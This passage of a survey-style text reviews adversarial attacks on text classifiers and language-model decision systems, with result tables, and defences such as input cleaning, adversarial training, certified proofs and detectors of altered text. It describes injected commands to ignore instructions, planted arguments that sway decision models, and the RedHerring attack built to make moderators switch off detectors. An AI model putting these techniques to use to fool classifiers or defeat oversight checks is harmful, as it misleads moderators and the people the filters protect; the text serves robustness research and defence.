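An attack can also fail because the classifier's confidence scores give it nothing to follow. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect on purpose. A classifier computes a raw score $l_c$ for each label $c$ and converts the raw scores into confidences that add up to 1:

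$$p_c=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_k\exp(l_k/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A very small $T$ pushes the highest confidence towards 1, and a very large one makes all the confidences nearly equal. Neither changes which label has the highest confidence, so the classifier makes the same mistakes.

In the earlier invented review, "A dull plot and wooden acting", the greedy search chose "drab" because it lowered the confidence most, to 0.66. With $T=0.01$, the confidence would be so close to 1 for every replacement that a computer would round it to 1, and the search could not rank the replacements.

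Raina and colleagues tested this on film reviews with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. The table gives its accuracy under four attacks.

| Classifier | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% | 31.4% |
| Overconfident | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 37.7% |
| Overconfident, attacked after recalibration | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% | 31.4% |

Training can also make a classifier overconfident by accident, so that it looks more robust than it is. A published form of adversarial training appeared to raise accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 56.5%, but it also made the classifier almost 100% confident in nearly all its predictions. After recalibration, accuracy under the attack was 18.4%. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales gradients during training. Adding that step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples,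 produced an apparent accuracy of 47.2%.

To recalibrate, the evaluator finds the temperature $T$ that best fits the classifier's confidences to the labels on a set of unaltered texts. The evaluator then attacks a copy of the classifier set to this temperature and tests the resulting texts on the original. This removed the illusion of robustness for overconfident classifiers but not for underconfident ones. For those, Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature at which a trial attack did the most damage, which is slower and takes many more queries. They recommend at least the simpler recalibration in every robustness evaluation. Recalibration requires the classifier's raw scores, which an outsider may not have. A label-only attack is another useful check, because changing the temperature doesn't change the labels.

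### Robustness to a single word

Accuracy under attack records whether an attack found a way to flip each text, but not how many ways there were. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, count them for the simplest kind of edit. For each word $w$ in the classifier's vocabulary, $\kappa(w)$ is the share of correctly classified sentences that flip when $w$ replaces one of their words, at whichever position works. The classifier's single-word robustness is

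$$\rho=1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\kappa(w),$$

where $|V|$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. If a vocabulary had only three words, with $\kappa$ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the average would be 0.2 and $\rho$ would be 0.8.

Computing $\rho$ exactly is slow, because a 30-word sentence and a 30,000-word vocabulary allow 900,000 swaps. For a BERT classifier, it took 197 GPU-hours on AG News and 115 on film reviews. Xu and colleagues therefore also estimate it. They hide each word in turn, use the gradient to predict which replacements would lower the confidence most, and test those first, stopping after a run of failures. They then try words that have already flipped many other sentences with the same label. The estimate counts only real flips but may miss some, so it is an upper bound on $\rho$.

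The exact values of $\rho$ were 90.9% for news and 83.8% for film reviews. Xu and colleagues also built an attack that tries only the 50 most damaging words, one at a time, and it succeeded on 82.7% of news stories and 93.5% of film reviews. A classifier can have a high $\rho$ and still be easy to attack because $\rho$ averages over the whole vocabulary, while an attacker needs just one word that works. In the table, the valid success rate is the success rate multiplied by the share of altered texts that readers said kept their label.

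| Attack on BERT | News: success | Kept label | Valid success | Film: success | Kept label | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 80% | 52% | 72.4% | 69% | 50% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 82% | 69% | 90.0% | 83% | 75% |
| Single-word attack | 82.7% | 87% | 72% | 93.5% | 93% | 87% |

The single-word attack looks even better after the correction, but it needs more access than the other two because finding the damaging words requires gradients. Xu and colleagues imagine an insider who leaks the list of these words to others.

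$\rho$ counts every flip, including those where the new word reverses the text's meaning and the classifier is right to change its label. Even a perfect classifier would therefore score below 100%, so $\rho$ is better for comparing classifiers on the same data than as an absolute measure of robustness.

On film reviews, the 0.1% of the vocabulary most able to flip classifications, about 30 words, could each flip as many as 49.4% of the reviews. On news the figure was 38.7%. Inserting "online", for instance, repeatedly changed the classification of business stories to technology. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025), MIT's account of the research, reports instead that these few words could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. That can't be true of the flips that $\rho$ counts, because 16.2% of all sentence–word pairs flip on film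 reviews. Even if those 30 words flipped every review, they would account for only 0.6% of the flips, since many other words can flip the same reviews. Chandler also quotes one of the researchers as saying that most adversarial sentences involved a one-word change, but in the paper the share for existing attacks ranges from 17% to 67% and exceeds half in only two of six cases.

### What size buys

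BERT, DistilBERT and DeBERTa are small models from 2018 to 2020, so their scores are now outdated and give little indication of how often a classifier built on a large language model will fail.

Larger models are not reliably harder to fool. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to find a string of ten tokens to append to the text. On film reviews, it succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was fooled more often than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, size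 helped somewhat on film reviews and on judging which chatbot replies were harmless, but not on spam.

Attacking a larger model takes more computation because each query does. But for models of every size, the success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation. The attacks used strings that would look like gibberish to a reader, so the results apply more to a spammer than to someone forging a news story. They also don't show how size affects resistance to synonym substitutions.

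*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which introduced the BODEGA benchmark, found that misinformation classifiers built on newer large language models were usually more vulnerable than their predecessors. Long inputs and high query limits also increased vulnerability.

### Which attacks still work

Hu and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of old and new attacks. They searched for edits against Jev, had language models remove those that changed the correct answer, and then sent the remaining edits to eight open decision models. They didn't search again for each open model, so the attack success rates for those models are lower bounds.

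| Change to the input | Query limit | Jev | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 256 | 9.1% | 3.2–10.4% |
| Paraphrase of one passage | 64 | 8.0% | 5.3–13.6% |
| Character edits | 1,024 | 24.1% | 6.7–12.7% |
| Someone else's opinion about the answer | 96 | 57.5% | 53.8–90.8% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 96 | 77.2% | 55.0–96.0% |
| Command to ignore the instructions | 96 | 92.0% | 52.8–89.7% |

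In one example, Jev has to pick what the question "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" is about, and the correct option is a limit. Jev still chose that option with a confidence of 1.00 after character edits, synonym swaps and a paraphrase. When the attack appended an argument that the direct answer must be the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96.

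An added argument leaves the customer's question intact, so the correct answer stays the same, but anyone who reads the whole message will notice it. A limit on edits or a ban on visible tampering would therefore exclude it, but an attacker who writes a support ticket or a post faces neither restriction. Arguments and commands also take fewer queries, with a median of 24 per success, compared with 109 for synonyms and 578 for character edits. In the one pair of models used to test whether reasoning helps, the version of an open model with added reasoning and further reinforcement learning was fooled slightly more often, entirely because it obeyed more injected commands.

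These results have two weaknesses. Language models, not people, judged whether the edits preserved the answer. Also, 586 of the 862 reference answers were Jev's own stable answers, although a panel of language models had agreed with nearly all of them.

Word swaps still work in some settings. The chain of attacks that Chen, Xiao and Liang built, described earlier, flipped 42.0% of short film-review sentences for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, more than four times the rate for synonyms on Jev. The chain had about four times as many queries, and the 42.0% counts flips without any review of their validity. The task probably matters too, because the sentiment of a short sentence can depend on one word.

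The attacker's effort also explains why typing errors seem harmless in some studies. Sultana and colleagues' prompted typos were unguided and barely affected their two targets, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, whereas Hu and colleagues found their character edits through a long search. Sultana and colleagues' feedback loop also worked when one model attacked another. When GPT-4o rewrote texts to fool Llama-3-70B, the success rate ranged from 47.8% on one set of spam to 93.1% on hateful posts.

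Injected commands fooled Llama on 38% to 100% of texts, depending on the task, but fooled GPT-4o on at most 5.8%. Sultana and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's resistance to its training to put the developer's instructions above anything in the user's text. The 92.0% rate for Jev suggests that some later decision models lack this protection.

### Languages other than English

Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, tested three language models in Polish without using any of them to search for adversarial examples. They trained a small Polish classifier on each task and used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the words, to find the words it relied on most. They then altered those words and gave the changed texts to the three larger models. In one product review, replacing the "b" in "słaba"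 ("poor") with a "6" changed the predicted rating from 1 to 2. The table gives success rates on tweets that may contain cyberbullying, averaged over different numbers of changed words.

| | Bielik-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered tweets | 65% | 82% | 87% |
| Look-alike characters, as in scanning errors | 48.8% | 36.8% | 23.2% |
| Neighbouring keys | 45.2% | 34.8% | 14.8% |
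| Related words, including synonyms | 17.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Missing accents | 8.7% | 1.3% | 4.1% |

Character edits did more damage than word swaps here, as they did with Jev. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because the models were not good at the tasks even before the attack. One small classifier that failed to learn the cyberbullying task gave every tweet the same label and still scored 86.6%. On a two-label task about unfair contract terms, the three models scored between 45% and 54%, about the same as guessing, so many of the correct answers that the attack flipped may have been lucky guesses. On online reviews of hotels and medical services, where Mistral was right 68% of the time, no type of edit flipped more than 3.2% of its correct answers.

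The results from Chrabąszcz and colleagues show that an evaluator can't apply English constraints to Polish unchanged. Even a minor typing habit like dropping accents can change a word's meaning, turning "kąt" ("angle") into "kat" ("executioner"). They did not run the same tests in English, so the results don't show that Polish is a weak point.

The contrast between models is even sharper in Arabic. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked five BERT-era sentiment classifiers, so the scores are also dated, but the differences between them are still informative. Arabic writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, and the data contained none. Inserting some cut AraBERT's accuracy from 94% to 2%, but MARBERT's only from 99% to 94%. Swapping letters for similar-looking ones reduced AraBERT to 0% and MARBERT to 86%. Alajmi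 and colleagues suggest that MARBERT had learned to cope with such noise from its training data, which included tweets in many dialects and mixed scripts. Replacing conjunctions with near-equivalents, which barely changes the cosine similarity, reduced AraBERT to 36% and left MARBERT at 97.5%.

Paraphrasing reversed the order of the classifiers. MARBERT's accuracy fell the most, to 14%, and all five classifiers ended between 11% and 28%. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so many of the paraphrases may have changed the sentiment. A summarisation model wrote the paraphrases, and Alajmi and colleagues checked them only with automatic similarity scores.

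## Making a classifier harder to fool

MARBERT's tolerance of altered spelling was probably a lucky effect of its training data. People who run a classifier can aim for such resistance deliberately by cleaning text before classifying it, training the classifier on attacks, proving that certain changes cannot alter its label, or adding a second program that flags altered texts. Each method stops some attacks but can make the system worse on ordinary text.

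### Cleaning the input

A cleaning step tries to undo the attacker's edits before classification. It usually starts by deleting zero-width characters, applying Unicode normalisation such as NFKC, and using a lookup table to replace the look-alike letters that NFKC misses. A spelling corrector then replaces each word missing from its dictionary with a close match, ideally one that fits the neighbouring words.

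A misspelling often has several close matches. "Gaced", the typing error from the film review, is one edit away from "graced", but also from "paced", "faced" and "raced". If the corrector picks the wrong one, the classifier receives a real word that the writer didn't mean. When an edit turns one real word into another, as with "film" and "films", there is no misspelling to correct. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) note in *S-GBT* that spelling correction is generally ineffective against word substitutions.

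Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) leave character edits out of their tests in *RTD-Guard* because spell-checkers often filter them easily. That reason applies only to systems that have a spell-checker. Character edits often fooled Jev, so a service built on it has good reason to add a spell-checker.

Cleaning can also damage text that nobody has tampered with. Spelling correction can change names, slang words and dialect spellings, because dictionaries lack many of them. Removing zero-width characters can introduce spelling errors in Persian, which uses one of them, and stripping accents can change the meaning of Polish words.

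The same idea could in principle work for synonyms, by making the classifier treat all similar words as one word, but a long chain of words, each fairly similar to the next, can connect opposites. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tested merging every word with its neighbours, those neighbours with their own neighbours, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

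Smaller groups avoid this. Bouri and colleagues tested several defences on IMDB film reviews with a small convolutional network, including SEM, a published method that gives each cluster of synonyms one code. With SEM, the classifier still correctly labelled 62.2% of the reviews it had got right before the PWWS attack, compared with 0.6% without a defence. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

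### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the text alone and changes the classifier. Write $\theta$ for the classifier's adjustable parameters, $L$ for its loss, and $B(x)$ for the set of acceptable altered versions of $x$, including $x$ itself. The aim is to find

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum describes an attacker who picks the acceptable version of each text that the classifier handles worst, and the outer minimum describes a defender who adjusts the classifier to do as well as possible against that attacker. There are too many altered versions to check them all, so in practice an attack program supplies the worst one it can find. If its search misses a worse version, the classifier isn't trained on it.

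Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, use the A2T attack to make adversarial training computationally practical. They train BERT normally for one pass through the data, then for three more passes with adversarial examples. Before each of those three passes, they shuffle the training texts and attack the current classifier until the number of adversarial examples reaches 20% of the training set's size. They then train on the original and adversarial texts together, weighting the two losses equally.

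The attack has to be fast because it runs again before every training pass. A2T ranks words by gradient, which avoids a separate query for each word, and checks sentence similarity with a small model that needs a tenth of the memory of the usual encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268.

The table shows how often five attacks succeeded against BERT before and after this training.

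| Attack | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 20.9% → 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 52.6% → 51.5% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 82.1% → 80.4% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 81.6% → 73.2% |

The training helped most against A2T itself. It also helped against the other attacks on the long IMDB reviews, but hardly at all against TextFooler, BAE and PWWS on the short Rotten Tomatoes ones. Those three attacks have loose constraints, so some of the remaining flips are probably invalid. Accuracy on unaltered text rose slightly on all three datasets, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB.

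Yoo and Qi also tried a version of A2T that takes its replacements from a masked language model. Training with it lowered accuracy on unaltered text and raised TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 55.9% to 67.7%. They suspect that many of these replacements change the meaning. If so, some training texts would have wrong labels.

### Why a fixed set of attacked texts gives conflicting results

Attacking the training set once, adding the results and retraining takes less computation. Jin and colleagues found that this made a classifier more robust, but Morris and colleagues did not, which may partly reflect chance differences between training runs. The measured improvement also depends on whether researchers reuse old adversarial examples or run a new attack. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT classifier on Yelp and showed them to their adversarially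 trained one, which labelled 87.2% of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler against the trained classifier, it succeeded slightly more often than it had against the ordinary one. The new attack found weaknesses that the old examples did not exploit, because those examples had been found by attacking the ordinary classifier.

A stored set of attacked texts used for training stops being the worst case as soon as the classifier's parameters change, and there are too many possible alterations for any stored set to cover. When Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of each IMDB review to the training data, accuracy under a genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%. Even with 64 copies per review, it stayed well below the accuracy of their own method.

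Extra training text can also make a classifier harder to fool when it doesn't come from an attack. When Yoo and Qi added reviews machine-translated into German and back to the training data, A2T's success rate on IMDB fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. Anyone who compared training on attacked texts only with training on no extra texts would attribute this gain to the attack.

### Training on disturbed word vectors

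Another way to avoid a slow search is to attack the vectors instead of the words. If $e(x)$ stands for the vectors of all the tokens in a text, the training looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that raises the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\,e(x)+\delta,\,y).$$

The method starts with a random disturbance to the word vectors, takes one step along the gradient, and scales the result down if it is longer than $\epsilon$. The disturbed vectors don't match actual words, so a spammer could not use them, but here they only need to be difficult training examples for the classifier.

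Tamber and colleagues compared this method with several others on models that score texts, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a reranker after different kinds of training, with the average number of search steps in brackets. The simple edits are misspellings and duplicated, deleted or swapped words. An edit attack succeeds if it gets an irrelevant passage to the top, while inserting an unrelated sentence succeeds if it raises a relevant passage's score at all. The last column gives a standard measure of search quality, out of 100.

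| Trained against | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Disturbed vectors | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 62.2 |
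| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| All four | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training on inserted text almost eliminated the reranker's weakness to such text but made it slightly easier to fool with edits. Training on edits did not help against inserted sentences. Combining the four methods gave broad protection without lowering search quality, though most edit attacks still succeeded eventually. The defence mainly slowed attacks down, and HotFlip swaps needed more than twice as many steps.

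The pattern was different for reward models, which score chatbot replies. Training them on inserted text also helped against edits, reducing the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. Protection against one attack may therefore carry over to another, but a classifier's owner can't assume it will. This matters for decision models like Jev, because added arguments and commands fool them far more often than synonyms do.

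### Proofs by interval bounds

Certified robustness replaces the search for failures with a proof that no alteration in a defined set can change the label. Jia and colleagues start from a list $S(x,i)$ of allowed words for each position $i$, including the original word. A word's vector $\phi(w)$ has many coordinates. For each coordinate $j$ they take the smallest and largest values among the allowed words:

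$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j,\qquad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j.$$

These ranges form a box that contains every allowed word. The method passes the box through the network one layer at a time, working out the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, no combination of allowed words can change the prediction.

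Suppose, for example, that "dull" has the vector (0.2, −0.6), "drab" has (0.1, −0.5) and "dreary" has (0.4, −0.4). The box around them runs from 0.1 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from −0.6 to −0.4 in the second. Suppose the classifier computes the score $-v_1+3v_2+1$ and labels the text negative if the score is below zero. The highest possible score in the box is $-0.1-1.2+1=-0.3$ and the lowest is $-0.4-1.8+1=-1.2$. Both are below zero, so the classifier is certain to label the text negative whichever of the three words it contains.

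The three words score −1.0, −0.6 and −0.6. The interval is wider because the box also contains points that match no word, such as (0.1, −0.4). If the formula added 1.4 instead of 1, the interval would run from −0.8 to 0.1 and the proof would fail, even though all three words would still score below zero. So a failed proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

The intervals tend to widen at every layer, so the method works only if training keeps them narrow. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss the intervals allow, and they enlarge the boxes gradually during training. On IMDB, their best classifier was provably correct on 74.2% of 1,000 reviews, and its accuracy under a genetic attack was 75.0%. Its true robust accuracy for this word list lies between those two figures, a far narrower range than attacks alone can give. Checking the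 proofs for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

The method reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made training take two to four times as long. The classifier was a small convolutional network, and the method does not extend well to deep models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not get a usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

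### Proofs by voting

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it needs only the classifier's labels. It makes many randomly damaged copies of a text, runs the classifier on each one, and returns the most common label. In one version, each copy keeps $s$ of the text's $n$ words and masks the rest.

Suppose an attacker changes $d$ words. Any copy that masks all $d$ of them is the same as it would have been without the attack, so the classifier labels it the same way. The attacker can influence only the remaining share of copies:

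$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

Each label's share of the vote can therefore rise or fall by at most $\Delta$. If the correct label leads every other label by more than $2\Delta$, it still wins after the attack. With two labels, this means a share above $0.5+\Delta$.

If each copy of a ten-word review keeps two words, there are 45 possible pairs, and 36 of them leave out any given word. An attacker who changes one word can therefore influence at most 20% of the vote, so a label with 75% keeps at least 55% and wins. If the attacker changes two words, this share, $\Delta$, rises to 38%, and the label needs 88% of the vote. With three changed words, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the label. Keeping five words in each copy would make the text easier to classify, but each word would then appear in half the copies, and the method couldn't guarantee the label against even one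 change. It has to hide more than half the text to guarantee any label against a change.

In practice, the program cautiously estimates each share of the vote from a random sample of copies, often hundreds or thousands. The guarantee then holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) measures how well a classifier that reads text and images together tolerates having random words replaced rather than masked. On texts that the classifier originally got right, accuracy fell to 75.7% with 10% of the text replaced, 32.4% with 25% and 3.8% with 50%. Masking lowers accuracy less, especially if the classifier has trained on masked text. When the random replacement affected only words added at the end, accuracy was still 88.8% at the 50% rate, but the guarantee then covers only attacks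 that add text there.

*SAFER* (2020) reduces the damage by making many copies of a text, replacing words in each with random synonyms, and having the classifier vote across the copies. Two texts that differ by a synonym produce similar sets of copies, so the votes on the original text are enough to calculate a bound on how much the votes could change under any allowed alteration. The synonym lists still group unrelated words together. The 2022 study of causal intervention found that SAFER gained some robustness only by lowering accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%. That study's own method, which adds noise to the classifier's internal representation of the text, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

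*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also fills the masked positions with similar words, then discards copies whose meaning has drifted. It multiplies $\Delta$ by a stability factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes the proof easier to obtain, so setting $\gamma$ too low would undermine the guarantee. Before these steps, a language model shortens the text to its most important words, and the certified number of changes applies to this shortened version. An attacker, however, edits the full text and might change which words the language model keeps.

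*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words instead of masking them. "A dull plot" and "a very dull plot" can both shrink to "dull plot", so the proof also covers inserted and deleted words. Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain understandable, so the method raises the deletion rate with length. It increased the median number of altered texts that each proof covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size amounts to perhaps four or five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 200-word text has about 12 million versions that are one substitution or insertion away, and every further edit multiplies the number by millions.

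### "Certified" figures that come from attacks

Bouri and colleagues limit how sharply a classifier's output responds to changes in its input by training it to keep down both the slope of the output and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For example, with a single input variable, if the slope is never more than 2 and the curvature never more than 1, moving the input by 0.3 changes the output by at most $2\times0.3+\tfrac12\times1\times0.3^2=0.645$. If the correct label leads by more than that, a move of this size can't change the classifier's prediction.

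This inequality could support a proof for each text, but the paper's headline figure of 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo questions is the share of 1,000 correctly classified texts that stayed correct under the PSO attack. Because the figure comes from this test rather than from proofs, a stronger attack could lower it.

The figure also leaves out the questions that the classifier got wrong before any attack. The new training lowered the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy on Yahoo to 63.3%, compared with 72.8% for GBM, an earlier method that limits only the slope. Multiplying the figure by ordinary accuracy gives an accuracy under attack of about 57% for the new method and 49% for GBM, so the new method is still better. On IMDB, the paper lists the new method as more robust to the PWWS attack, at 80.3% against 76.3% for GBM, but the same calculation gives 64% for the new method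 and 69% for GBM.

### What a proof covers

A proof based on a word list covers only the substitutions on that list. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight neighbours per word in a counter-fitted embedding and use a language model to remove those that fit badly. An attacker who takes synonyms from WordNet or HowNet can use substitutions that aren't on the list, and Bouri and colleagues object that many certified methods unrealistically assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. The proof also doesn't cover paraphrases, misspellings or added arguments.

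Some of the listed words may also be wrong, because few of the neighbours that Chiang and Lee checked were true synonyms. When they are, the proof guarantees that the classifier will ignore a change that ought to matter. In one example from Jia and colleagues, "best" can be replaced with "better". This is harmless if the only labels are positive and negative, but "one of the better films" might deserve fewer stars than "one of the best films".

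### Detecting altered texts

Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a program that flags suspicious texts for rejection or for a person to check. Zhu and colleagues built theirs from ELECTRA, a language model whose original training task was to spot words that another model had replaced. ELECTRA estimates how likely each word in a text is to be a replacement. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens, submits both the original and masked versions to the classifier, and flags the text if

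$$\big(p_c(x)-p_c(x^m)\big)^2>0.09,$$

where $c$ is the label that the classifier gave the text as submitted, $x^m$ is the masked version and $p_c$ is the confidence in $c$. The threshold corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

In one news story about an email scam, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news, with 0.54 confidence. After the detector masked the suspicious words, the label changed back to science and technology, with 0.96 confidence. Confidence in world news had fallen by at least 0.5, so the squared change was at least 0.25 and the detector flagged the story. Masking a few words of an unaltered text usually has much less effect, because the words that look most out of place tend to be names and other rare words that matter little to the label.

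Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on four word-substitution attacks and three datasets. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary texts by mistake, it caught between 96.3% and 100% of the adversarial examples. It processed 2,444 texts in 35 seconds, compared with 384 seconds for WDR, a detector that deletes each word in turn.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for a busy website. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are adversarial, the detector catches about 980 of them but also flags 9,900 ordinary posts, so about one flag in eleven is correct. The detector also needs a version of ELECTRA for the language in question. Because it looks for words that don't fit their context, it would probably do worse on a fluent rewrite by a language model.

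### Forcing false alarms

Detectors give attackers another target. *RedHerring Attack* alters a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right label. A moderator who sees enough of these alarms may stop trusting the detector, and a company may switch it off.

The attack ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, then uses BERT to suggest words to insert beside the most influential one. It looks for an insertion that triggers the detector while the classifier's label stays correct. If none works, it keeps the insertion that brought the detector closest to triggering and moves to the next position. The attack needs labels and confidence scores from both the classifier and the detector.

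The paper tests three detectors. WDR looks for unusual changes in the classifier's output as it deletes words. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence drops. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the input and flags the text if the label changes. The attack lowered accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points for WDR, 62 for FGWS and 39 for UAPAD. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews with a BERT classifier, FGWS's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 20.9%. The classifier's own accuracy rose by more than 10 points because the attack favours insertions that keep the label correct.

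Three annotators then saw texts with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, and judged whether an attack was taking place. By majority vote, they agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of texts altered by PWWS and 87% of unaltered texts. There were only 40 texts of each kind, and agreement among the annotators was modest. It is also debatable whether the alarms on RedHerring texts were false, since someone had altered those texts. The detector was wrong only if an alarm means that the classifier has been fooled. A moderator who takes an alarm to mean that someone has tampered with the text has less reason to lose faith in the detector.

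Training WDR on RedHerring texts barely helped. With one classifier, its accuracy on new RedHerring texts rose from 11.0% to 16.4%. Ignoring the detector's alarm whenever the classifier's confidence is above about 0.9 was simpler and worked better. On news stories, this raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered its detection of PWWS texts from 96.8% to 88.9%.

### Testing with an informed attacker

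The confidence rule works against PWWS because the attack stops as soon as the label flips, which usually leaves the classifier unsure. An attacker who knew the rule would keep going until the classifier was confident in the wrong label, and the rule would then override the detector. Ebrahimi and colleagues' HotFlip attack on news stories showed that this can be done.

Huang and colleagues make the general point that defences without proofs often offer no guarantee against attackers who adapt to them. If an evaluator generates adversarial examples against the bare classifier and then switches the defence on, the test shows only that the defence stops people who don't know about it. The results of Zhu and colleagues are of this kind, because the attacks in their tests never saw the detector. For a system with a detector $D$, a better test changes the goal function so that an attack succeeds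 only if

$$F(x_{adv})\ne y\quad\text{and}\quad D(x_{adv})=\text{no alarm}.$$

The attack then searches for texts that get past both programs. The evaluator should test an input cleaner the same way, passing every query through it so that the search keeps only edits that survive cleaning. After adversarial training, the evaluator should run new searches with large budgets and include kinds of attack that the training did not use. If the defence makes random choices, as smoothing does, the attack should query each candidate several times so that the result doesn't depend on one random outcome.

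A valid proof of robustness holds however much the attacker knows, as long as the attacker stays within the set of changes the proof covers. An informed attacker would use changes outside that set, so evaluators should also test a certified classifier against paraphrases and added text.

| Defence | What it covers | What gets past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the input | Misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible characters | Real words, paraphrases and added arguments | Little computation, but mistakes on names, slang and some languages |
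| Adversarial training | Attacks similar to those in training, and only partly | Longer searches and other kinds of attack | Repeated attacks during training; little or no loss of accuracy if the attacked texts keep their labels |
| Interval bounds | Every combination of the listed words, with certainty | Anything off the list | Training two to four times as long; accuracy down from 89% to 81% on IMDB; impractical for deep models |
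| Randomised smoothing | Any listed synonyms, or any few word changes, with high probability | More changes than the proof allows, and whole rewrites | Many classifier calls per text and lower accuracy |
| Detecting replaced words | Words that don't fit their context | Probably fluent rewrites and attackers who know the detector | Two classifier calls per text, false alarms and moderators' time |

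## What the attacks mean for classifiers in use

Laboratory attacks usually target a single classifier that allows unlimited queries and returns its confidence each time. Few classifiers in use are that exposed, and their attackers have different goals. The table compares four common uses.

| Use | Who attacks | What the altered text must still do | Feasible attempts | Who suffers from mistakes |
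|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering email | Senders of spam and phishing | Look normal and get a click | Millions of messages, but little feedback | People who receive the scam; honest senders whose mail disappears |
| Moderating abuse | People posting insults or threats | Be readable to its target | A few posts before the platform reacts | Targets of abuse; users whose harmless posts disappear |
| Detecting misinformation | Authors of false or manipulative posts | Keep the claim and be believable | Perhaps 10 to 100 posts a day | Misled readers; authors of accurate posts |
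| Detecting machine-written text | Students and marketers | Pass as acceptable work | Many on public detectors, often one on the detector that counts | Teachers; honest writers who face an accusation |

### Invisible characters in phishing email

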